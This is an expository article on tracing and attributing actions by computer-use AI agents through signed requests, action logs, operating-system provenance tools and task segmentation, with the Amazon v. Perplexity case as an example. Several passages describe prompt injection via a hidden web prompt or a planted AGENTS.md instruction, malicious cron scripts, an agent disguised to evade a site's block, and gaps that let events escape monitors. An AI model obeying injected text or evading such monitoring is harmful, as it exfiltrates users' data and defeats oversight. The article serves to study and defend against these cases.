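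The signature also belongs to the operator, which may use one key for millions of customers. If the file-sharing service receives a signed request with Alice's login cookie, it has good evidence of which company's agent made the request and which account the agent used. But it has no evidence that Alice asked for the upload, that she started the agent, or that the upload was related to her expense claim.

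An unsigned request is weak evidence that a person made it. When an agent clicks in Alice's ordinary browser, the browser sends its usual requests unsigned, because it has no key for signing as an agent. To sign requests from her computer, the agent's developer would have to protect a key there or have a server sign each request.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Signing is voluntary, and some developers don't want their agents to identify themselves. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in a federal court in California in November 2025, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised the agent's sessions as ordinary Chrome browsing, continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and got around a technical block within a day.

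Amazon says a business that shops for customers should do so openly and respect a store's decision not to take part. It argued that undisclosed agents create security risks and degrade its service to customers. Perplexity replied that the agent belongs to the user and has the user's permissions, so Amazon has no more right to exclude it than to choose the customer's browser. It also said that login details stay on the customer's device, and accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements.

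Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold later that month.

Neither order finally decided the case, and the injunction concerned access that Amazon had expressly refused, so it is weak support for a general duty on agents to identify themselves. The judge's distinction still matters for delegation records, because a record naming Alice as principal is evidence that she gave permission, not that the website did.

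Amazon has the stronger practical argument on tracking, because a site can't keep a useful record of agents that look like customers. But identification also lets a site block an agent, possibly for commercial reasons, even when its customer wants to use it. Perplexity's objection to such blocking still applies if the agent signs its requests.

### What an action log should contain

An account or a signature identifies an agent, but doesn't explain why it pressed a button. To find out why, the investigator needs the harness's log, with at least the following fields.

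| Field | What to record | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The full text, its author and any later messages | To judge whether an action served the task |
| Identity | Agent account, session number and principal | To connect the log with delegation records |
| Versions | Model, harness and tool definitions | To tell whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Requested action | Its name, all its inputs and its request number | To reconstruct what the model asked for |
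| Target | Window or page, name of the control, and coordinates | To make a click readable |
| Screenshots | The image before the choice and the image after the action | To see what the agent saw and what changed |
| Result | Whether the harness ran, skipped or failed the action, and any error | To separate requests from actions |
| Approval | Who or what approved it, when, and what they were shown | To establish authority for that action |

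Saving only the model's requests leaves gaps in the log. In Anthropic's tool, a click request may have no coordinates, and the click then happens wherever the pointer already is. Anthropic also offers a separate tool for web pages, and both tools have actions named "screenshot" and "key". An agent can use the two together, each with its own coordinate system, so the log must record the toolset's name with every action.

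The log should tie each approval to a request number and keep the text that the person saw. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to ask before each one, because a single reply from the model may contain every step of a transaction. An entry that reads "Alice approved reply 12" could cover choosing budget.xlsx, picking a shared folder and pressing "Upload". If Alice saw only a description of the first step, her approval is poor evidence that she agreed to the last.

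A complete log can also contain secrets. If Claude has to log in to a site, Anthropic suggests putting the username and password in the prompt, inside tags. A harness that stored the full prompt would store the password too, unless it removed the text between those tags first.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for recording much of this in a common format. They define separate entries for running an agent and running a tool, with standard names for the agent, model, conversation, tool and individual tool call. Monitoring software can then show a run as a timeline even if it involved several companies' products. The text of prompts and the inputs and results of tools are optional because they can be sensitive, so a log can follow the standard and record that the agent called a click tool without recording where it clicked. The conventions cover tools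 in general, so developers of computer-use agents may have to add their own fields for screenshots and approvals. Field names have changed between versions, which is another reason to log the version in use.

### A requested click and its effect

Even a log with every field filled in can mislead someone who reads "click" as "upload". Suppose that at 14:32:07 the model requests a left click on the "Upload" button and the harness returns "OK". At least four things could have happened:

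- The service received budget.xlsx.
- A notification slid over the button just before the click, and the agent opened a chat message.
- The button worked, but Alice's login had expired and the service rejected the file.
- The upload began and failed a minute later, after the agent had moved on.

The request and the result are identical in all four cases. The next screenshot would probably show the chat message, and might show an error if the service had already rejected the file. It wouldn't reveal the late failure, because the service might still discard the file after a virus scan even if the web page shows a progress bar at 100%.

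It's better to log the request, the harness's result and any later check as separate entries, each with its own timestamp, than to merge them into one entry such as "file uploaded". The entry for the check can stay empty, and an investigator can fill it in later from the service's records by matching the log to effects elsewhere in the system.

The log should also include the model's explanation of its action, recorded as a claim rather than as fact. The explanation may identify the intended button, which helps distinguish a misplaced click from a bad decision.

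### What the products record

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents, comes close to the full log. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation at scale* describes a screenshot replay of each session and a list of actions with their types, coordinates, times and context. A summary of each run gives the instruction, the duration and the number of times the agent referred a matter to a person. The product also records which websites, desktop applications and stored credentials the agent used, without exposing the credentials to the model. The announcement mentions only the number of referrals, so a company that needs proof of approval should check whether it can also find out who answered and what they approved.

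Settings determine how much of this is kept. Copilot Studio can store all data, all data except screenshots, or a minimal record. Excluding screenshots keeps a great deal of sensitive material out of storage, but for an agent that works from images, it may leave a list of coordinates with no record of what was there. The data can be kept for as little as seven days or indefinitely. Microsoft promises that the replay and logs show "exactly what the agent saw and did", which may be fair for what happened on the screen, but they don't show what a website did afterwards.

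Anthropic's API leaves logging to the developer's harness, so two products built on the same Claude model can keep different logs. The API gives each action the model requests an ID and requires a result for each, which makes a good log easy to build. A company buying such a product has to ask the developer what the harness saves.

Agents that run on employees' computers are more likely to be missing from central logs. When Anthropic released Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, in early 2026, it stored conversation history on the user's computer. Anthropic told business customers at the time that their audit logs, data exports and Compliance API (which passes records to a company's monitoring systems) did not capture Cowork activity. Administrators could send Cowork events to their own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, but someone had to set this up.

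OpenAI's Codex, which can also run locally, can similarly export events through OpenTelemetry, including each tool's result and whether the user or a configuration rule approved its use. The source of the approval matters because a rule can approve an action that nobody looked at. In OpenAI's original documentation for the feature, exporting was off by default, and Codex removed the text of prompts from the events unless an administrator chose to include it. A company could therefore have a list of approved commands without the instructions that led to them.

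Microsoft's November announcement includes tools to discover and investigate agents on employees' computers, which may narrow this gap for companies that use Agent 365. At other companies, the lack of an agent session in the central log at 14:32 is not evidence that Alice uploaded budget.xlsx herself. An investigator would first have to find out which agents were installed on her computer and whether each one was sending its events to the central log that day.

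## Joining the agent's log to interface and operating-system records

Suppose the harness's log shows an agent clicking "Upload" at 14:32:07. The computer's records show Chrome opening budget.xlsx two seconds later and then sending data to the file-sharing service. Neither record refers to the other, so an investigator has to join them by comparing times, names and programs. An investigator who does this carelessly can connect the file to the wrong click and blame the wrong person.

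### Dependence explosion

Operating systems can record which program opened which file or network connection. An investigator can put these records into a provenance graph and work backwards from a suspicious event to its possible causes. This method works well for a program that reads one file, writes another and exits.

It works badly for the browser that Alice opened at nine in the morning. By 14:32 it may have contacted hundreds of websites and read dozens of files, and the records don't show which of these affected the upload. A cautious analysis therefore links the upload to all of them. Researchers call this dependence explosion. If a browser receives 300 inputs and then produces 40 outputs, the graph has 12,000 possible links, of which perhaps a few dozen are real.

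*UISCOPE* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Bob, an office clerk who is downloading a program in Chrome when a phishing email arrives. He follows its link and clicks a button labelled "Get iPad". The page has placed an invisible "Transfer" button from his bank's website over it, so his click sends company money to the attacker. The company's security software raises an alert about the connection to the bank. When an investigator tries to trace that connection back, the records lead to Chrome, and from Chrome to every site Bob visited.

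One way to shorten the list is to keep only unusual events. NoDoze, an existing tool that does this, drops the phishing site in this example because the site runs on WordPress's popular hosting service, and keeps two harmless sites that people rarely visit. Even if the investigator found the right site, they wouldn't know whether Bob meant to transfer the money. For that, they need to know what was on his screen and what he clicked.

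### Dividing a browser's history by interface event

UIScope, the system that Yang and colleagues built for Windows, divides a program's history at each interface event. It uses the accessibility interface to record changes of focus, button presses and selections, and saves the tree of on-screen elements with each one. File, process and network events come from the tracing system built into Windows. UIScope then joins the two sets of records with three rules:

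1. If elements appear on the screen or disappear from it, the cause is the control that the user operated just before. A new web page, for example, belongs to the link that Bob clicked.
2. If a program opens a file or connection, the cause is the interface element that was active at that moment. Anything opened between two interface events belongs to the earlier one.
3. Later activity on the same file or connection belongs to the element that was active when the program first opened it.

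Rule 3 covers background activity. Bob's download was still running when he clicked "Get iPad", but Chrome had opened that connection earlier, so UIScope attributes it to the page where the download began. UIScope traces the connection to the bank back to the "Transfer" button. The graph also shows the "Get iPad" button in the same position, which is good evidence that the page tricked him.

Yang and colleagues ran UIScope on seven computers for a week of ordinary use, 463.4 hours in all. It recorded about 473,000 interface events and produced an average of 3.05 MB of interface logs an hour. They estimate that the Windows system events take up around another 210 MB a week. In a separate test of 14 applications, collecting interface events slowed 13 of them by less than 1%. FileZilla, a file-transfer program with its own accessibility code, took 19% longer.

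They also staged six attacks modelled on real ones, and UIScope found the root cause of each. In one, which was close to Alice's case, an insider downloaded sensitive files from a company server, compressed them and sent them out through Outlook. Six attacks are too few to give an error rate, but the researchers measured accuracy separately in 12 desktop applications with little background activity. Matching by timestamp alone assigned 97.41% of system events to the right interface event. Adding the rule about when a program first opened a file or connection raised this to 99.97%.

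UIScope was less accurate on Chrome, where it assigned between 86.55% and 96.22% of events correctly with 10 to 30 websites open. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of sites rose. Web pages open new connections on their own, often for advertising, and UIScope assigns these to whatever the user last interacted with. An attacker could exploit this by setting a timer so that a harmful connection opens well after the click that led to it. The Chrome figures are more relevant to computer-use agents because these agents do so much of their work in browsers.

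UIScope predates current agents, and its method assumes "only one human user action at a time". That assumption is reasonable for Bob, but it fails if an agent working through a browser extension presses "Upload" in one tab while Alice types in another. If Alice moves to a new field after the agent's click but before Chrome opens budget.xlsx, rule 2 would assign the file to Alice's field. An agent that sets the file by a DevTools command might produce no interface event, and UIScope would then assign the upload to whatever Alice last touched. These failures follow from the rules, but Yang and colleagues didn't test an agent, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the failures would occur.

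UIScope also doesn't distinguish an agent's click from a person's. Its own test events came from a tool that replays user actions. But an investigator can match its records to an agent's log, because each interface event includes a time, a process number, the control's name and the rectangle the control occupies on the screen. If the harness logged a click at (512, 742), the investigator can undo any scaling of the screenshot and look for a control whose rectangle contains the resulting point. If that control is an "Upload" button, and UIScope recorded a press of it within a fraction of a second of the logged click, the match would be convincing, unless Alice was using the same window.

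### Matching model traffic to kernel events

Tools built for agents usually start from the conversation between the agent and its model. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs no changes to the agent. The tool uses eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator run small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each program before loading it, for instance to make sure it will finish, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs.

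AgentSight uses eBPF in two places. It attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses, where it can copy requests to the model before encryption and replies after decryption. It also watches the kernel for new processes, opened files and network connections. Three rules connect a reply to the events that it may have caused:

- Lineage: the event came from the agent's process or from a process that it started, directly or through others.
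- Time: the event came soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Shared arguments: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

If a model's reply contains a command to read notes.txt, and 80 milliseconds later a child of the agent's process opens notes.txt, all three rules link the reply to the file access. The rules find likely causes, and are most convincing when they all identify the same one. Zheng and colleagues go too far when they write that these signals "definitively establish causal relationships", because two commands from the same agent can use the same file within half a second, and an agent can write a script that does something quite different ten minutes later.

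AgentSight adds little to an agent's running time. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three programming tasks with and without the tool, three times each. AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average, from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code.

In the main security test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which told the agent to send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole chain, from opening the page to sending the file, and merged 521 events into 37. It then passed these to a second language model, which judged them to be an attack. The merging gives an investigator much less to read, but the reduction doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers didn't report how many of the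 links were correct or how many of the attack's events were missing.

### Clicks in a program that the agent did not start

AgentSight also uses its lineage rule to limit the volume of data. Its kernel programs pass on only events from the agent and its descendants. This suits a coding agent because every command it runs starts a new descendant process.

A click doesn't start a process in the same way. If Alice opened Chrome from the desktop, it isn't a descendant of the harness, even when the agent later clicks inside it. When the agent presses "Upload", Chrome opens budget.xlsx and makes the connection, so AgentSight's filter would discard both events. The trace would contain the model's request for a click but not the click's effects. This is an inference from the design, since Zheng and colleagues didn't test this case. The filter would include the browser if the agent had started it,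 as could happen on a machine reserved for the agent.

The other two rules would also be weaker. A command usually contains the name of the file it uses, but a request for a left click at (512, 742) contains nothing to compare with budget.xlsx. If the agent types the file's path into a dialog, the name appears in the model's reply, and argument matching could help again. The time window is a problem because a web page may wait several seconds before sending a file. If the harness runs on another machine, a half-second difference between the two clocks would make the time window useless.

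Removing the filter would bring back Chrome's events, along with everything else Chrome did that day, so the investigator would again face dependence explosion. A better join would go through the interface records. The investigator would match the action log to the "Upload" button by time and position, then use UIScope's rules to link the button to budget.xlsx. Each half of this join exists, but neither research group tested them together.

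### Labels that travel with files

Scheduled work causes a similar problem even for agents that use only the command line. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to cron, the Linux program that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, cron starts the script, which connects to an attacker's computer. By then the agent may have exited. Because the script descends from cron and runs an hour later, it can't be linked to the agent by process ancestry or by matching events within milliseconds of each other.

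AgentLoupe assigns a numbered label to each new prompt sent to the model and attaches that label to whatever the agent touches. A process passes its label to the processes it starts and the files it writes, and a labeled file passes its label to any process that later opens it. Labels can also pass through network connections. In the cron test, the label went from the agent to the script, then to the process that cron started, and then to the connection. An investigator could then trace the connection back to the model exchange that produced the script.

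A second test involved two sessions. In the first, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance about a project. In the second, an agent given an ordinary request read the file and ran the command it contained. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed both links, which seems right given its filter and time window, but they list a direct comparison on such cases as future work.

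On the three timed tasks, AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same computer. Almost all of the difference came from passing labels around.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use a simpler version in which a process or file either has a mark or doesn't. They express the rule in Boolean algebra. Let m_t be a row of zeros and ones, with one position for every process and file and a 1 wherever there is a mark at time t. Each event, such as a process writing a file, gives a matrix C_t with a single 1 that connects the source of the influence to its destination. Then:

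m_(t+1) = m_t ∨ (m_t ⊗ C_t)

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, and ∨ means "or". In words, the destination gains a mark if the source has one, and all existing marks remain.

Under this formula, marks can spread too far because no event turns a 1 back into a 0. If Alice's browser reads one file that an agent wrote, the browser stays marked until it closes, and every file she saves from it in that time is marked too. The result is dependence explosion again. Agent-Warden also associates a parent process with a marked child when the child ends, even if the parent never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues chose to accept some false links so that they could keep track of short-lived processes.

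AgentLoupe limits how far labels spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping only a cross-reference to the old one. It also stops older labels from replacing newer ones and blocks labels from other sessions. Bao and colleagues say that dependence explosion remains a risk, and that they haven't measured how often labels are wrongly applied or missed.

Agent-Warden also doesn't yet follow Unix-domain sockets or shared memory, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. Linux programs commonly use both to communicate with the display system, so an agent's click could reach Chrome without carrying a mark. Following these channels would probably not be enough, because the display system exchanges messages with every program that has a window, and a mark that passed through it could spread to all of them. Both points are inferences, as neither system's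 tests included a graphical application.

### Leaving ambiguous links blank

All of these systems can make a link on incomplete evidence. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, argue that for accountability, a false link can do more harm than admitting that the cause is unknown. Their system has an optional matcher that connects a command in the agent's log to an operating-system process only when there is exactly one candidate.

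For each command s, the matcher looks for new processes over the next three seconds, or less if the command finishes or another begins. It collects those with a compatible program name or the same arguments in a set K(s). The rule is then:

- If K(s) contains one process r, link s to r.
- If K(s) is empty or contains several processes, make no link.

ExecWeave calculates a score for each match but never uses it to choose between candidates. If the agent runs a Python script at the same moment as the user's own Python program starts, the matcher may find two compatible processes and make no link, which is called abstention. A rule that picked the process nearest in time might link to the user's program by mistake. ExecWeave labels the links it does make as inferred and notes that they don't prove causation.

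Wong and Chen tested the rule with negative controls, which are cases designed to produce false links. When several compatible processes were present, the matcher abstained as intended, while a version forced to pick the nearest one made false links. They then deleted the true process from the records and left one compatible but incorrect process. The matcher linked the command to this only remaining candidate, so abstention does not protect against missing records.

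ExecWeave's standard collector can miss short processes because it takes periodic snapshots of what is running. In one set of trials, it found a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs when it took snapshots every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it took them every 500. At the slower setting, it also missed a process that lasted a quarter of a second in 17 of 30 runs. A command that copies a small file could easily finish in less time than a quarter of a second.

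The collector also increased running time, by a median of 408.8%, 85.2% and 62.3% on three test workloads. The largest increase was for a job that took less than a tenth of a second without the collector, so the time spent starting and stopping the collector explains much of it. The 62.3% increase is harder to explain this way because that job took about four seconds. The workloads read and wrote files and started processes, whereas a real agent spends much of its time waiting for its model, so the slowdown in ordinary use may be smaller.

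A much simpler rule, which compared only the program's path and also required a single candidate, did as well as the full matcher on the controlled cases. Abstaining when there isn't exactly one candidate seems to matter more than the details of how the matcher compares names.

Sometimes the only defensible answer is that the log doesn't show who authorised an action. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs can fit several accounts of who authorised what. Suppose Alice has given her agent two jobs, an expense claim and a summary of the department's budget, and the log contains at least two actions. If nothing in the log depends on which job an action served, an investigator can divide the actions between the jobs in more than one way without changing any entries. Reading budget.xlsx probably belongs to the summary,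 but an upload a minute later could belong to either. More precise clocks wouldn't help, because something has to record the job when the action takes place.

### What the tests covered

| System | What the tests used | Share of links correct | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UIScope | Windows desktop applications and browsers, with no AI agent | 99.97% in 12 simple applications; 86.55% to 96.22% in Chrome | Under 1%, except 19% for FileZilla |
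| AgentSight | Command-line agents, mainly Claude Code, on Linux | Not measured | 2.9% on average |
| AgentLoupe | Claude Code on Linux, with two staged cases | Not measured | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | One scripted chain of processes and files on Linux | The whole expected chain in 120 of 120 runs | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| ExecWeave | Artificial event records and one real agent run on Linux | No overall rate | 62.3% to 408.8% |

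The workloads differed too much for the last column to be read as a ranking. Agent-Warden's perfect score in the accuracy column comes from repeating one prepared scenario, in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated program later read. Cui and colleagues ran it 30 times with each of two versions of the software on each of two computers. The result is good evidence that the marking works reliably in this scenario, but it doesn't show how often marks would be right on a busy machine where Alice was also working.

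UIScope is the only system in the table with accuracy figures for graphical applications, and its tests didn't include an agent. The other four systems were tested with agents or imitations of them, but on commands and files, so their results are weak evidence of how well clicks can be matched. A command usually starts a process and often contains a file name, which gives a matcher two good clues that a click in an open browser doesn't provide. Wong and Chen list browser agents among the cases that their results don't cover.

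Before a company uses any of these systems to decide whether Alice or an agent uploaded budget.xlsx, it will have to test the system on that kind of work.

### How to test a join

The tester needs to know the true cause of each action in the test from a source that the join doesn't use. The following procedure combines methods from these studies and adds steps for graphical work.

1. **Record the truth separately.** Put a different random number inside every test file and keep a list of who will upload each one. A test website can then read the number from each upload and identify its true cause. Wong and Chen did something similar for processes, by having the test program keep its own receipt of each process that it started. The person who runs the join should not have the list.
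2. **Use every route that the agent uses.** Include uploads by mouse click, accessibility action, DevTools command and shell command, in a browser that the agent started and in one that was already open. Report the results for each route separately, or many easy shell commands could hide a failure on clicks.
3. **Have people and other programs work at the same time.** Alice should upload files of her own within seconds of the agent, sometimes in the same browser and with the same file name. A backup program should read the test files too. Include delayed uploads, handovers and one agent with two jobs.
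4. **Remove evidence.** Repeat part of the test after deleting the true process, interface event or log entry. A good join will leave most of these links blank. Wong and Chen's impostor case suggests that many joins will name the wrong cause instead.
5. **Fix the settings first.** Choose the time window on one set of runs and measure accuracy on another. Otherwise the tester may simply have found the window that suits those particular clicks. Measure the difference between the computers' clocks as well.
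6. **Compare with a simple rule.** Linking each upload to the nearest earlier click is a suitable one. If an elaborate system does no better, its complexity isn't buying accuracy.
7. **Measure the cost.** Run identical work with and without the monitoring, in random order, and check that both runs completed the same steps.

Wong and Chen calculate that 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 88.6%, at the 95% confidence level. A join that attributed one upload in ten to the wrong cause could therefore pass a 30-trial test by luck. Testing several hundred uploads for each important route would be much more informative.

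Scoring should count correct, false and withheld links separately, because combining them can be very misleading. Mishra and Sharad simulated agents working on overlapping jobs and calculated recall, the share of a job's actions that a method assigned to that job. A method that combined time windows with session records had a median recall of 100% on all three types of work. But recall doesn't count actions that the method wrongly adds, so a method that assigned everything on the computer to Alice's expense claim would also have 100% recall for that claim.

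Suppose that a test has 200 uploads by agents and 100 by Alice, and that two joins give these invented results:

| Result | Join that always picks the nearest click in its window | Join that abstains when unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's upload, correct click | 170 | 140 |
| Agent's upload, wrong click | 20 | 2 |
| Agent's upload, link withheld | 10 | 58 |
| Alice's upload, linked to an agent | 30 | 1 |
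| Alice's upload, no link to an agent | 70 | 99 |

The nearest-click join finds 85% of the agents' uploads, and the cautious join finds 70%. But 50 of the nearest-click join's 220 links (about 23%) are false, compared with 3 of the cautious join's 143 (about 2%). A security team listing files to check after a suspected leak might prefer the nearest-click join, since a false link wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. The cautious join is much safer for deciding whether Alice broke a rule.

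The tester should also check how the system displays a withheld link. The file-sharing service's entry still reads "Alice uploaded a file", so a blank space next to it will look like confirmation that Alice did it. The display should show that the cause is unknown and list any candidates checked during the join.

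## Following one task across several applications

An investigator can link a single click to a file or a connection by joining records. But a task may involve hundreds of clicks in an email program, a spreadsheet, a database and a website, and these programs have no shared ID that marks the clicks as part of the same task. To find out which task an upload belonged to, the investigator has to divide the events into tasks and trace how data moved between the applications.

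### Logs without a task number

Process mining uses the records that software keeps to reconstruct how people carry out work. Its usual methods need a case identifier on every event, such as an order number, to group the steps of one order. Logs of clicks and typing rarely have one. In *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs*, Abb and Rehse (2022) reviewed 12 research approaches to recording such events and found that most of the logs had no case identifier at first. Some researchers added one later from session numbers, user names or another system's log. In all nine commercial tools that Abb and Rehse examined, a person had to add the identifier by hand.

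Six attributes did recur across the logs: the type of action, the target element, the application, the element's place in the interface (such as a worksheet within a workbook), any text entered, and the time. Abb and Rehse built a nine-component reference model around these attributes. One component is the task, but each adopter must decide what counts as a task and how to recognise it.

The model's user component doesn't suit agents very well. It can represent a program, but each action has only one user, so to record both the agent and its principal, a company would have to add a component, which the model allows.

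Abb and Rehse also show how a log can leave out too much. In their example, a whole login is recorded as one event when the user presses the button, so an earlier attempt with the wrong password disappears. This suits their purpose of automating the workflow. An investigator would want a record of the failed attempt, especially if it was unclear whether Alice or the agent was at the login page.

### Finding tasks by repetition

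One way to divide an unlabelled log is to look for sequences that repeat. Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs*, do this to find office routines that software could take over. Their method has four steps:

1. Remove the data from each event and keep its context. "Enter Albert Rauf in the Full Name field" becomes "edit the Full Name field", so the same step looks identical for every customer.
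2. Draw a graph with one point for each distinct action and an arrow wherever one action directly followed another.
3. Find the loops. If a clerk adds one customer after another, "Submit" leads back to "New Record", and that backward arrow marks the end of one round and the start of the next.
4. Cut the log at those points.

The method found every segment in nine artificial logs, the largest of which had 2,000. It also found the right number of segments in two recordings, each of a researcher doing 50 rounds of a different office task, though the segments' contents had small errors. When the researchers interleaved those recordings to imitate someone working on both tasks at once, the method found 50 segments instead of 100, because it merged each round of one task with a round of the other.

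Logs from two university employees who processed scholarship applications gave mixed results. One employee confirmed that the routines found in their log were correct. The method found no correct routine in the other log, because that employee kept switching between worksheets just to look at them.

This approach might work for an agent that enters 200 invoices in a row. It is a poor fit for an agent that does a job once, since there is no loop to find, or for one that works while Alice is using the same computer.

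The method can also destroy evidence when it prepares the log. It removes redundant events, such as a copy command that the user immediately follows with another, but an investigator would want to know if the first command put a confidential figure on the clipboard. It also removes the data from each event, including the copied text, which may be the best link between a spreadsheet and the form where the text ended up. An investigator can still use the method on a duplicate of the log, as long as the original stays intact.

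### Finding tasks by meaning

Newer methods use language models to interpret events. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) turns timestamped entries such as "ClickedLayoutRibbon" into descriptions of higher-level activities. This method doesn't need actions to repeat, but someone still has to decide how much activity counts as one task. *FOCAL* (2026) describes a session where a person downloaded an image, edited it in Photoshop and prepared slides in PowerPoint. FOCAL correctly divided the session into three tasks, while a simpler method broke it into many short fragments. If a user had asked an agent for "slides with an edited photo", though, an investigator would probably want to treat all three as one task.

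Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address interleaved work in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*. A model compares the screenshots before and after each event and describes what happened, in which application and to which file. Their system groups the events into activities, such as submitting a change request, and then assigns the activities to tasks one at a time. For each task, it keeps a short summary and a list of identifiers, such as file names and web addresses. It adds each new activity to the closest existing task or starts a new one, and a final pass merges tasks with the same objective.

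The identifiers help when a task moves between applications. In one example, the same website appears as "study-frontend" in a code repository and as "review-trial.web.app" in a browser. A summary alone might change along with the work, but the list of identifiers can connect the two names.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues cut up recordings of people at work and shuffled the pieces, so that between 2 and 15 tasks were interleaved. They scored the results with the Adjusted Rand Index. It takes every pair of activities, checks whether the system was right to put them in the same task or in different ones, and corrects for lucky guesses:

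ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

A perfect division scores 1, and random grouping scores about 0. The system averaged 0.974 over 126 shuffled recordings, and its count of tasks was off by about half a task on average. It couldn't have separated the tasks by application alone, because 96.7% of task pairs shared at least one application.

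That is a strong result, but the test was probably easier than ordinary work. Each piece contained at least ten activities, whereas episodes of task switching in the original recordings had a median length of five semantic actions, the smaller units that make up activities. The interleaved recordings also all came from people. The researchers separately tried the system on 74 successful runs by coding agents, and it identified the assigned task in 93% or 99% of them, depending on which model judged the answers. But each run had only one assigned task, and the agents used tool calls rather than a screen.

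In a sample of the system's decisions, the most common mistake, at 6.8%, was to treat a phase of a task as a separate task. Another 2.4% involved tasks that shared a workspace, such as two analyses in the same notebook. The system could make this kind of mistake with Alice's expense claim and budget summary if both used budget.xlsx.

The system also puts each activity in exactly one task, so if the agent opened budget.xlsx once for both jobs, that activity would be recorded under only one of them. An object-centric log avoids this limitation. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) describes such logs as linking events to orders, invoices, documents and other objects in many-to-many relations. One upload can then be linked to a file, a supplier and two tasks.

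*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how reliable such labels are. The researchers' system, MAP, describes each trace at four levels: the input, what it did and changed in the interface, the method it belonged to, and the goal. It can record that a user selected a button and, separately, that a dialog box closed. The researchers compared MAP's labels with manual labels for 2,342 actions by people and agents. The two sets of labels agreed on 79.5% of the methods, averaged across traces. Of the 136 method errors that the researchers inspected, 93.4% concerned where one step ended and the next began, and few involved the wrong name for a correctly divided step.

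MAP can also output "Unknown" when a trace has too little evidence. It did so for under 1% of the labels in the main dataset, far less often than it disagreed with the manual labels, so a definite label from a system like this is weak evidence that the label is right. If an action log already contains a task number that the harness assigned when the instruction arrived, an investigator should start from that number and use these methods to fill gaps.

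### Copied text, renamed files and exports

The content an agent moves between applications can link them even when their logs have nothing else in common. The strength of the link depends on how the agent moved the content.

A complete record of copied text covers its path from the source cell to the clipboard and then to the destination field. Leno and colleagues' copy event contains the application, the user, the source element and the copied content. To track the effect of a paste, Abb and Rehse recommend recording the destination field's current contents.

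Windows and macOS keep a number that changes whenever the clipboard's contents change. If a harness logs the same number just after a copy and just before a paste, nothing replaced the copied text in between.

The chain can break in several places:

- Windows can notify a monitor that the clipboard has changed, but not that another program has read it. Without a log entry for the paste, an investigator has to infer it from the destination.
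- An agent may read a figure from a screenshot and type it, so the clipboard is never involved.
- A clipboard event doesn't prove that anyone copied text from another application, because tools such as Liu and colleagues' TACTILE also use the clipboard to enter text.
- Some remote desktops and phones share a clipboard with the computer. The copy and the paste may then be on different devices, each with its own number.

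An investigator can also compare values across applications. If a customer's 11-digit reference appears in a spreadsheet and then in a database, one probably came from the other. A match on a common number such as 100 is very weak evidence, because it could easily be a coincidence.

Renaming a file breaks any link that relies on its name. Most file systems give each file an internal number that stays the same after a rename on the same disk. A copy gets a new number, and an edited file often does too, because many programs save by writing a new file and swapping it for the old one. A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, stays the same when the file is renamed or copied but changes with any edit. It's best to record both the number and the hash.

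Exports are harder to trace because the new file may share neither a number nor a hash with its source. If the agent exports a customer report as a PDF, linking the PDF to its source requires matching an export entry in the database's log to the file that the browser wrote moments later. Many applications log changes to data but not exports. Two exports made a second apart can also be impossible to distinguish unless the log or the files contain a report number.

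The last link connects a local file to the copy a service received. The service may rename the file, convert it or unpack an archive, and its activity page may show only a file name. A matching hash from the service would be strong evidence that the contents are the same. Without one, the investigator has to rely on the name, size and time.

### A minimum event record

A useful record has to keep these links and show how well each one is supported. Four labels are enough:

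- **Observed:** a program that could see the link recorded it as it happened.
- **Declared:** a person, the agent or its harness stated the link.
- **Inferred:** an investigator or a matching rule worked it out from other records.
- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't support one answer. The record should list any candidates.

Each of an event's links has its own label, so a single upload might have an observed input route, a declared task, an inferred source file and an unknown approver.

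| Field | What to record | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered time | Time, which clock supplied it, and a sequence number | Which event came first? |
| Session | Login or desktop session, and the agent's run | Where did the action take place? |
| Agent | Its identity and version | Which agent, if any, chose the action? |
| Principal | The person or organisation it acted for | On whose authority did it act? |
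| Task | A number assigned when the instruction arrived | Which instruction was the agent working on? |
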